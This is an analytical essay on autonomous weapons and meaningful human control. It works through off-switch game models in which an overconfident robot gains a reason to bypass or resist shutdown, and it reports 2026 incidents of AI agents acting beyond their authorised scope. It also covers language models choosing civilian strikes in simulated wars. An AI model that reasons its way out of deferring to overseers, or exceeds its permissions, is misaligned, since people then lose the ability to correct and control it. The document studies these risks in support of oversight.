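If a machine can form its own view of its orders, it matters whether people can still correct it. *Corrigibility* is a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. A machine can lack this disposition without fearing death. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A drone sent to stop an ammunition truck cannot do so once its operator has switched it off, so if it pursued that goal single-mindedly, it would have a reason to prevent the shutdown.

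Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their game between a robot and a human, the robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot aims to do what is good for the human but is unsure how good the proposed action would be.

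Suppose the action is a strike on a truck. The strike is worth +10 if the truck is carrying ammunition and −40 if it is carrying refugees, and switching off is worth 0. The robot assigns a probability of 0.9 to the truck carrying ammunition.

- Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5.
- Waiting for a supervisor who never errs is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, because the supervisor stops every strike on refugees.

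Waiting is better by 4 points, which is the harm it avoids. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than acting, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either well or badly. The robot needs no built-in obedience, because the human's decision gives it information about its own goal.

Real supervisors make mistakes, so suppose this one errs at a rate *e*, whether the truck holds ammunition or refugees. Waiting is now worth 9(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 9 − 13*e*, which is more than 5 only if *e* is below 4/13, about 31 per cent.

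If better sensors and reasoning raise the robot's confidence to 0.99, acting is worth 9.5 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.3*e*, so waiting is better only if the supervisor errs less than about 4 per cent of the time. The robot would no longer have a reason to defer to an officer who is wrong one time in ten, though it did at the lower confidence and the officer is no worse than before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch. A very confident weapon could calculate that it should not defer to an ordinary officer either.

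By these numbers, bypassing the officer may be the better policy if the robot's confidence is justified, but the result is much worse if it is not. Suppose the robot puts the probability at 0.99 when it is still 0.9, and the officer errs 10 per cent of the time. The robot acts, expecting 9.5, but acting is really worth 5, and waiting would have been worth 7.7. The off switch therefore fails when the robot is overconfident, which is when people most need it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports this by proving that, when the human is imperfect, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

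Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a general formula for a robot whose estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve. Its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here σ² measures the robot's uncertainty, and E[π′] measures how closely the human's permission tracks the real value of the action. μ is the robot's average estimate of that value, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot waits for the human's permission when Δ is positive. The first term shrinks when the robot is more certain, or when the human's decisions have little to do with the action's real value.

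Designers could keep the robot artificially unsure of itself, but it would then perform worse. In the paper's simulations, this loss grew when the robot had more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues infer that oversight will probably be harder to maintain as decisions become more complex. Their conclusion is close to Davidovic's claim, although it comes from a mathematical model rather than military cases.

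Designers could also change the value assigned to hitting refugees from −40 to −500, which would raise the threshold at 0.99 confidence from 4 per cent back to about 34 per cent. As with Arkin's governor, the result would then depend on a number that somebody had entered beforehand.

### What the game leaves out

A single error rate does not distinguish between wrongly stopping a good strike and wrongly allowing a bad one. Suppose that, in the original example, the supervisor stops a share *f* of the good strikes and allows a share *m* of the bad ones. The advantage of waiting over acting is then 4(1 − *m*) − 9*f*. If an officer approves everything, this is zero. The robot has no reason to bypass that officer, but the officer prevents nothing, so a machine that always waits for permission is not necessarily under anyone's control. If a cautious officer stops every bad strike and half of the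 good ones, the result is negative, which gives the robot a reason to act alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume, more favourably, that people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake.

The game also has no penalty for waiting, whereas in combat the truck may get away. In the example with 0.9 confidence, a penalty of more than 4 points would make it better not to wait, even for a perfect supervisor. At 0.99 confidence, that threshold falls to 0.4 points.

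The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. The user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and they have these values if the code runs:

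| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user cannot tell which code it is proposing. The user's best policy is then to allow the code on the new system and refuse it on the old one, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant runs old-system code at once and asks only about new-system code, the average rises to 1.75. The assistant therefore does better by sometimes bypassing the user, even though the user makes no mistakes.

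Garber and colleagues also prove that the machine can always defer without loss if the human has all of its information, and that it never needs to defer if it has all of the human's. Data fusion pushes towards the second situation, since an agent that receives every sensor feed and every message at headquarters has most of its commander's information. The commander still knows better what "stop" and "avoid" were supposed to mean, so questions about the order are the most worth asking. Simple remedies such as giving the human more information or the machine less can backfire by making the machine defer less often.

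The largest assumption is that the robot already aims at what is good for the human. Developers do not build today's language-model agents to run this calculation, and nobody can assume the agents have that aim. Corrigibility also does not protect against an unlawful order, because the robot would wait for permission and the person who gave the order would grant it.

The game shows that people have only conditional control over a machine that calculates whether to defer to them, and that the condition becomes harder to meet as the machine grows more confident. It does not show that weapons will resist shutdown. Engineers can avoid relying on the machine's calculation by building a switch that the software cannot reach.

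### Limits outside the software

In 2026 several developers' own agents exceeded what people had authorised, including in security incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic reported, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI shelved one planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it carried out tasks without asking permission, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

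OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off that supports Davidovic's argument. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, she says developers have to balance keeping a model within its scope against avoiding "laziness" when it meets an obstacle. An army would face the same trade-off. It wants drones that keep looking for the trucks after finding the road blocked, but the same persistence can also lead them to do things the commander didn't mean to allow.

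OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, the model before the shelved one, was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. This is the developer's own assessment, but it is evidence that control does not always decline as capability rises.

Those who think the danger to weapons is exaggerated can reply that these were software agents, mostly in tests. Many of the known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never planned to release, according to Mint. An agent on a computer network can reach many other machines, while a drone's battery or fuel limits its range and its supply of warheads limits how often it can strike. A drone with fuel for 20 minutes can't fly for an hour, however its software interprets its orders. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI cut off its most capable models' internet access before it resumed training them, which is a similar kind of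 restriction.

The reply is good on the scale of harm. Eight drones with one warhead each can make at most eight strikes, and none can fly into the next province. The reply also fits Davidovic's call for controls that no language model interprets, and Zárdai's exception for simple machines with a carefully set range. But physical limits do not determine what the drones hit within their range. The bridge, the trucks and the queue of family cars are within a few hundred metres of each other, and one warhead is enough to destroy a car. Tighter limits would also take away some of what the army wanted from an agent, such as time to wait until the queue had cleared.

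Physical limits are also much better suited to a weapon than to the software that Davidovic is most worried about. A battle-management agent has no fuel or warhead to limit, and it can reach every sensor and weapon that an army connects to it. The army could connect it to cameras but not to weapons, and leave an officer to choose the targets, but the officer would still choose from the picture the agent had put together.

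## Whether people can supervise a weapon that plans for itself

An officer who picks targets from a picture that software has put together may be controlling the attack or only approving it. Davidovic and those who support a ban, existing law or built-in limits do not all agree on which is more likely. They differ partly over what control is and partly over what people can do in practice.

### What would count as control

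The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The group wanted a person to have adequate information about the target and the effects of an attack, start the attack with a positive action, and be accountable for it. A year later, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control asked for much more, including full awareness of the target area and a way to abort the attack quickly.

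Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, objected that hardly any weapon in history would pass this stricter test. Commanders have attacked without a complete view of the target area since at least the catapult, and nobody can call back a stone. Horowitz, later a Pentagon official, and Scharre proposed three requirements:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
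- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon so that people can control it effectively, and its operators have proper training.

These requirements exclude someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on, because that person fires the weapon but has no real control over it. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft too far away to see meets them, because the pilot combines the sensor readings with other knowledge to judge whether to fire. Horowitz and Scharre also accept automatic defences against missiles, even though nobody approves each shot. At least 30 countries had such defences by then.

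Their historical argument is weaker for a drone that circles for half an hour and can choose a different target during that time. People had less need to call back a thrown stone because it couldn't change targets.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. The paper applies this theory to people and machines acting together and sets two conditions for meaningful human control.

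*Tracking* means that the weapon's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. This includes situations that didn't arise. For example, the drones would have held fire if the truck had been carrying refugees. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very well, but did so by detecting snow in the background.

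*Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the weapon understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The same person has to understand both, so the condition isn't met if the programmers know the drones' weaknesses but consider their use the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the drones can do.

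### Where the two accounts disagree at the river

Suppose the commander at the river is in the loop and approves a strike on a truck. The commander is well trained, knows that the drones passed their tests, and sees a clip of a heavily loaded truck that came from an ammunition depot. Horowitz and Scharre could reasonably count this as control.

But suppose the software learned to recognise ammunition trucks by the mud on their wheels, because the trucks in its training images had all driven on dirt roads. This truck does contain ammunition, so the strike is lawful. The tracking condition is still not met, because the drones would have proposed a strike on a muddy farm truck just as readily. Horowitz and Scharre could reply that proper testing would have exposed the problem. If the tests were thorough and missed it anyway, the strike would satisfy their account but not the tracking condition.

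The two accounts also differ if the commander orders the drones to fire on the whole queue and the drones refuse. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's Delft account, a system can respond to the reasons of designers or legislators instead of the operator's, so the drones may be under meaningful human control even while they disobey their commander. Horowitz and Scharre's requirements are about operators, and an operator whose weapon unexpectedly refuses an order has lost some control over it. Supporters of built-in refusal therefore have a good reason to prefer the Delft account.

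For planning software, the most important difference between the accounts is how they treat divided work. Horowitz and Scharre accept that nobody needs the complete picture. A pilot can rely on the officer who selected the target, because that officer is then responsible for the selection. But when an agent rather than an officer decides what "stop" means, there may be no person who made that decision. Requiring somebody to understand and endorse the agent's choices could repair their account, but that requirement is close to the tracing condition. Tracing therefore seems the better test for a weapon that plans, although an army can more easily check whether its operators have been trained.

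### Crews who had a minute, or four

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when an American Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the symbol on the Patriot operators' radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically, and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

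The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit, but the British inquiry found many other causes. The Patriot's computer used very broad criteria to identify anti-radiation missiles, based on those from around the world instead of the threat from Iraq. The army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice at recognising false alarms. The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

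Under both accounts of control, this was a failure even though people decided to fire. The crew lacked the information and training that Horowitz and Scharre require, and the computer was tracking a flight profile that a friendly aircraft could also have. Yet the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, and American investigators found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

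Less than two weeks later, in April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Extra supervisors add little protection if they all rely on the same wrong information.

Patriots destroyed nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the invasion and shot down these two aircraft, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the rate of friendly fire at 18 per cent of engagements, which matches two out of eleven. Its researchers recommended redesigning the automation around effective operator control and reconsidering how much expertise crews need, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. The Defense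 Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that the troops should have played a greater role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. That conclusion applies even to the Tornado, which a crew chose to fire on, because the computer had already done most of the identifying and the crew could not redo it in the minute they had.

The crew of the USS Vincennes failed in the opposite way when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of a possible threat, while his ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats. The investigators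 thought stress and unconscious distortion of the data had probably played a major part.

The Vincennes crew might have spared the airliner if they had trusted their machine more, whereas the Patriot crew needed to trust theirs less. Telling supervisors to be more sceptical would therefore fix the Patriot crew's problem but worsen the Vincennes crew's. Supervisors need a way to know when the machine is wrong.

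Supervising a weapon that plans for itself remains difficult. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the factors Navy investigators cited included too few opportunities for the ship to train with the rest of its carrier group.

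None of these crews supervised a machine that interpreted orders or made its own plans. A crew supervising an agent would have more to check, but it might also have more time, because a truck in a queue moves much more slowly than a missile.

### Experiments on automation bias

Accident inquiries can't show how often supervision fails, because nobody investigates the occasions when a crew correctly overruled its computer. In experiments, researchers can count both failures and successes. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It leads people to miss problems that the machine doesn't flag and to follow its advice when it is wrong.

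In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues used a simulated flying task to test how people rely on automated advice. Some participants had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, while others had only the instruments. Participants with the computer missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to flag, while those without it missed about 3 per cent of the same events. When the computer recommended something wrong, participants followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the instruments were correct and contradicted it.

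These effects are large, but the participants were students, not trained crews. In a study closer to military work, published in 2024, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave an identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. This somewhat supports the American emphasis on training, although the respondents had nothing at stake and were not watching eight drones.

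*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that people agree with an AI system more often if they see its recommendation before forming their own view. A supervisor at the river could therefore look at the footage and record a judgement before seeing the agent's proposal. This would take longer, and the agent would still have chosen the footage.

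### Limits that training may not remove

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, doubts that training can solve the problem. Her paper *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* describes cognitive, epistemic and temporal limits on the operator.

The cognitive limit arises because people save effort by handling routine decisions with quick, automatic reasoning, which tends to suppress doubt and ignore missing evidence. They deliberate only when something seems to require it. Using computers encourages quick reasoning, and users tend to treat a sophisticated machine as the expert. Schwarz allows that experience with a particular system might help. But frequent software updates may prevent operators from ever forming a reliable idea of how it behaves. A supervisor might spend a year learning that the drones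 are overconfident about heavily loaded trucks, only for an update to change this overnight.

The epistemic limit concerns what the software and its operators can know. Software can use only what engineers can turn into data, and a chair is easier to represent this way than friendship or enmity. Operators also know less about the software than about a human colleague. An operator who knows a commander's prejudices may recognise them in a doubtful order and challenge it, but a bias in training data is much harder to notice. Language models weaken the point about data because they can use written reports, but their judgements are no easier to trace.

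The temporal limit comes partly from speed, since some automatic defences finish an engagement in seconds. Schwarz adds that a machine which predicts threats and recommends action makes people feel that they must act now instead of deliberating. This time pressure is a serious problem for missile defence, but less so at the river, where the drones can circle while a supervisor thinks, unless the army has given each supervisor too many of them.

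Schwarz's argument is theoretical, and some of it would also apply to a pilot who fires at a distant aircraft based on a radar reading. She wants to keep meaningful human control as a legal idea, since it can preserve at least some human involvement, but she doubts that anyone can exercise it well enough for the decision to be morally theirs.

Mitchell and Ghosh work at the AI company Hugging Face, and Passi at the research institute Data & Society. They argue that supervising agents can itself make people worse at it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

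1. An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than a person can read them, and keeps asking for approval.
2. People tire and approve without looking closely. Experienced programmers, for example, take an agent's stated plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.
3. Because the agent does the underlying work, people lose the skills they would need to spot its mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.
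4. If developers then use these approvals to train the next version, the software may learn to produce whatever tired people approve.

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed existing research and ran no experiments. Much of their evidence comes from programming, chatbots and older kinds of automation, and they present the last step as a possibility. An army could avoid that step by not training its drones on supervisors' approvals. It could slow the loss of skill by making crews regularly identify targets without the software, as the paper recommends.

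They also recommend planting known errors to see whether the supervisor catches them. At the river, a staff officer could insert a request to strike a "truck" that is plainly a bus. A supervisor who approved it should be given a break. Engineers would have to ensure that approving a planted request could never release a weapon, and each one would take time away from real requests. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure without supervising any better.

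### Thirty seconds for each request

If each of the eight drones proposes an attack every four minutes, two requests arrive every minute. A single supervisor has 30 seconds for each. If a sound judgement takes two minutes, the number of supervisors needed is

drones × minutes per judgement ÷ minutes between requests = 8 × 2 ÷ 4 = 4.

Those four people could keep up only if they worked without pause and the requests arrived evenly. If requests arrive at random and some take longer to judge than others, the four will fall further and further behind. With five supervisors, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of just over a minute before anyone looks at a request. With six, it is about 17 seconds. Using six supervisors for eight drones, plus people to replace them when they tire, would defeat much of the purpose of letting one operator direct a fleet.

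The two-minute figure is an assumption. Recognising a lone rocket launcher in a field might take ten seconds, while deciding whether a truck in a queue of family cars is a lawful target could take much longer than two minutes.

Having too few supervisors leads to missed targets when the supervisor is in the loop, and to unexamined killings when the supervisor is on the loop. Suppose one supervisor takes two minutes over each judgement, and the drones can fly for half an hour. They could send 60 requests in that time, of which the supervisor could judge 15. With the supervisor in the loop, the other 45 would go unanswered and some ammunition would get across. With the supervisor on the loop, if each drone carries one warhead, all eight could fire within the first four minutes, and the supervisor would have finished judging only two of the strikes by then.

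The army could also have the software send fewer requests. For one supervisor to spend two minutes on each, the software would have to drop three-quarters of them. Davidovic would object that software was now filtering the commander's choices, but a filter that can only discard attacks is less dangerous than one that can launch them. If it wrongly discards an attack, ammunition gets through, but no one at the bridge is killed. The remaining problem is that the supervisor would see only the requests the software is most confident about, including any it has wrong.

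### Setting the limits beforehand

Supporters of existing law can avoid this arithmetic by having people exercise control before launch. Mark Roorda, a legal scholar whose work Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, argues that a commander who follows NATO's targeting procedures properly will use an autonomous weapon only where it behaves as intended. If the commander uses it elsewhere, responsibility traces back to that decision. Peter Asaro and others reply that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens.

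Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control doesn't require a person to be close to the attack in time or space. They doubt that current procedures are enough, because a commander would have to assess the weapon's abilities, the battlefield, the risk of tampering and the operators' training all at once. People with an official duty to understand all this may still not understand it.

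For a radar-homing munition, control in advance can work well, since people set its targets, area and time limit before launch. The time limit matters because the commander's information goes out of date. Suppose a road is empty at launch and civilian cars arrive at random, one every 20 minutes on average. The chance that no civilian car has arrived is about 78 per cent after five minutes but only 5 per cent after an hour. Closing the road to civilians would reduce the risk to them more than any time limit. The Delft philosophers similarly suggest giving self-driving cars their own lanes, so that they never meet a cyclist they might misjudge.

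An agent that sets its own sub-goals makes some of these limits less dependable. Separate equipment can enforce a boundary on the map or a ban on striking the bridge's coordinates, whatever the agent plans. But it can't enforce a limit on target type in the same way if the agent decides what counts as an ammunition truck. Limits on strikes also don't cover a drone's other actions. To separate a truck from the cars around it, an agent might adopt the sub-goal of scaring the other drivers away by flying low over them. That would break no rule about area, duration or targets, but it could cause a crash or a stampede on a crowded bridge.

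A commander can check for this by asking whether the worst thing the drones could do within the limits would be acceptable. On a closed military road, the worst strike might hit the wrong army truck. The commander could reasonably accept that, in which case the agent's choice of sub-goals matters little. At the bridge, the worst strike would kill a family, so the limits control the attack only if the agent also makes good choices within them. Control in advance therefore works for reasoning weapons in roughly the places where the ICRC would allow autonomous weapons anyway. Elsewhere, it depends on evidence that the agent is reliable.

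The army could instead require the agent to request approval before changing its plan. This would restore some control over sub-goals but bring back the problem of time. Eight drones that each revise their plan every four minutes would generate the same two requests a minute, and a change of plan may take longer to judge than a strike.

### An experiment that could decide

Much of this dispute is factual, and an army could test it in a simulator. Trained crews would supervise eight simulated drones given the river order. Some crews' drones would use fixed target profiles, some a basic agent and some a more capable one. Other crews would supervise human pilots who interpreted the same order, to show how well people do without an agent.

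The organisers would vary how often requests arrive, whether crews approve each strike or only set limits beforehand, and whether the drones have a built-in veto. They would also deliberately include unlawful strikes. Some would show the problem in the clip that the crew receives, and others only in footage that the agent left out.

The main measures would be how many unlawful strikes go ahead and how many lawful ones are wrongly stopped. The crews should also predict what the drones will do next, since the ICRC's argument depends on whether users can foresee it.

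| Position | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Crews cannot reliably foresee what the agent will do, even with enough time and staff | Crews predict its strikes well and let through no more unlawful ones than with human pilots |
| Existing law and commanders | Trained crews who set narrow limits do about as well as crews who approve each strike | Unlawful strikes rise sharply when crews stop approving each one |
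| Limits built into the machine | The veto stops unlawful strikes that crews miss | It stops only what crews would have stopped anyway, or blocks too many lawful strikes |
| Better reasoning makes control harder | With the more capable agent, crews' decisions depend more on what it shows them and less on the facts | Crews catch as many hidden problems with the more capable agent as with the basic one |

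The test would need about 200 planted unlawful strikes in each condition to distinguish a crew that misses 10 per cent of them from one that misses 20 per cent, and more if the same few people judge all of them. It would also have to include long stretches in which the agent is right, because a crew that expects a trick every few minutes will stay more alert than one that has seen nothing wrong for hours. Some crews would have to repeat the test after several months of working with the agent, to show whether they gradually lose skill as Mitchell and colleagues expect.

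## Whether reliability can be shown before use

A commander who sets limits before launch still depends on the weapon to choose targets well within them, unless anything it could hit there would be acceptable. At the river, family cars share the road with the ammunition trucks, so the army would need to know how often the drones choose wrongly before launching them. Armies have long collected such evidence for missiles, but much of that experience doesn't apply to software that interprets orders.

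### Why a missile is easier to test

Engineers who test an anti-ship missile know roughly which conditions matter, such as speed, altitude, the state of the sea and the size of the target. Because the same physics governs every flight, a missile that hits at 5 kilometres and at 15 will probably hit at 10, so a few dozen firings and a good model of its flight can cover many cases.

A language-model agent has no such short list of conditions. Its inputs include the commander's order, whatever its cameras record and every message it receives. If testers described the scene at the river by only ten features, such as the weather, the traffic and the wording of the order, and allowed five values for each, there would be 5¹⁰, or nearly 9.8 million, combinations. A simulator that ran one a minute would need more than 18 years to run them all.

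War also produces scenes that no tester thought of. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, gives an example in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). An image recogniser that correctly identified a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine in normal positions misidentified them in unusual ones. A bus on its side is rare on an ordinary road but not on a battlefield. Image recognition has improved a great deal since 2019, so this particular mistake is less likely now, but testers still can't predict what the next one will be.

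The enemy will look for such mistakes. A missile changes little in the three months after it passes its tests, but a maker may replace an agent's software twice in that time.

Engineers can avoid much of this work for some conventional programs by proving mathematically that they will never do certain things. Nobody could produce such proofs for machine-learning systems in 2016, when the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*. Developers can test and observe these systems, but the results are much weaker evidence than a proof.

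### What clean trials can show

Suppose a drone goes through *n* trials without attacking a wrong target. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The bound falls as the number of trials grows, but it never reaches zero. To show that the drone fails less than once in 1,000 trials, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If it fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and they need about 4,700 trials.

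At ten trials a day, 3,000 trials with live drones would take 300 days. A simulator could run them much faster, but the result would apply to real trucks and dust only as far as the simulated ones resemble them.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers write 30 scenarios and run each one 100 times, they have 3,000 trials but only 30 situations. If the agent behaves much the same way each time it meets a scenario, the 3,000 trials provide little more evidence about new situations than 30 would, and for 30 trials the formula gives 3/30, or 10 per cent.

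Another assumption is that the trials resemble what the weapon will meet in use, but an enemy can make sure that they don't. Suppose the drones ignore signs of civilians in only one situation in 1,000, when smoke drifts across the road at dusk. An enemy who discovers this can light fires at every bridge and then film the results. Testers should hire people to search for such weaknesses. But if the searchers find nothing, no formula can turn that into an error rate for the drones, because the outcome depends on how clever the searchers were compared with the enemy.

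### Long plans and rare targets

An agent that plans has more chances to go wrong than a weapon that reacts to one signal. If a plan has 50 steps and each is 99 per cent reliable, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. For the whole plan to be 99 per cent reliable, the agent could fail at only about one step in 5,000.

That calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. A good agent notices some of its own mistakes, and if it corrected half of them in time, the figure would rise to about 78 per cent. But one error can also lead to others. An agent that has wrongly noted that a truck came from an ammunition depot may interpret everything it sees afterwards on that assumption. Testers should also count harmless failures separately from harmful ones, since a drone that gets lost and flies home has failed without hurting anyone.

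Rare targets cause the same problem for identification that rare unlawful orders caused for a machine that refuses. Suppose 1,000 vehicles use the road and 20 of them are military. The software detects 95 per cent of the military vehicles and misjudges only 2 per cent of the civilian ones:

- It flags 0.95 × 20 = 19 military vehicles.
- It also flags 0.02 × 980 = 19.6 civilian ones.

On a road where almost all the traffic is civilian, about half of the vehicles the software flags are civilian, even though it correctly leaves 98 per cent of civilian vehicles unflagged. On a closed military road where 900 of the 1,000 vehicles are military, the same software would flag 855 military vehicles and 2 civilian ones. A commander's choice of road can therefore reduce the share of flagged vehicles that are civilian far more than most engineers could by improving the software.

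A second check also helps if its errors are independent of the first's. Two such checks that each misjudge 2 per cent of civilian vehicles would both misjudge only 0.04 per cent, or fewer than one vehicle out of 980. But if both confuse water tankers with fuel tankers, the second will not catch that mistake. The test report should therefore give error rates for the traffic the army expects and list the errors the checks share.

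### How language models have behaved in simulated wars

No public test measures how often a language-model agent on an armed drone attacks the wrong vehicle. The nearest published evidence comes from computer simulations. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) put each of three models through 30 simulated crises. Every crisis was the same aerial conflict, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. The model played six invented countries over 14 turns. Each country could take three actions a turn from a list of 30, which included messages, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike.

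Drinkall used two legal measures and two moral ones. The legal measures counted strikes on purely civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps, and on *dual-use* targets, which serve both civilians and the military, such as bridges and power stations. Strikes on civilian targets conflict with the principle of distinction. Dual-use strikes can be lawful but need careful judgement about proportionality. The moral measures used an expected number of civilian deaths for each civilian or dual-use target, averaged from three historical attacks. This number ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. One measure was the average number of expected deaths across strikes on these targets, and the other was the number for the worst strike in each run.

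| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one civilian strike | 67% | about a third | 17% |
| Civilian strikes per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected deaths per strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Expected deaths per strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

Llama also had the highest figures for the worst strike. The setting made little difference to civilian strikes, although two models attacked fewer dual-use targets in the South China Sea. The rise in expected deaths over time matters most for an agent that works through a long plan, because a test that stopped after the first few turns would have missed it.

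The results are imprecise. Gemini made a civilian strike in 5 of its 30 runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6 to 35 per cent. The only statistically reliable difference in the number of civilian strikes was between Llama and Gemini. Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strikes may have encouraged the models to use them, that the death tolls are rough, and that the simulation left out uncertainty and random events. The study also had no human comparison, so we can't tell whether officers would have done better in the same game.

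The simulation also tested a different kind of failure from the one at the river. A model that picks "refugee camp" from a list has not misidentified its target, whereas the drones would most likely fail by mistaking a refugee truck for a military one. An army needs to rule out both failures, and good cameras help only with misidentification.

A model can know the rules and still attack civilian targets. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American military law and ethics rules, including one about what limits an attack expected to kill 15 civilians. GPT-4o got 95.4 per cent right, the joint best score, yet it attacked civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's runs. The set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but a weapon reviewer shouldn't accept an exam result as evidence of how a model will behave.

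Newer models have done better, but not well enough to settle whether they are reliable. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in January and February 2026 on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92 per cent of the decisions where a legal limit applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85 per cent. The most common violation was disproportionate force. Models usually broke a rule because they failed to detect that it applied. Telling them to reason step by step raised compliance by about 4 percentage points on average.

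The results were much worse under conditions closer to those on a drone:

- Three small models that could run on a laptop complied only 31 to 38.5 per cent of the time. They took nearly half a minute for each decision.
- When engineers compressed the weakest of them to run faster, its compliance fell from 31 to 7.5 per cent.
- When 40 per cent of the intelligence was contradictory, Claude Opus 4.6's score for the quality of its decisions fell from 0.84 to 0.48. Models tended to pick one report and ignore the conflict instead of becoming more cautious.

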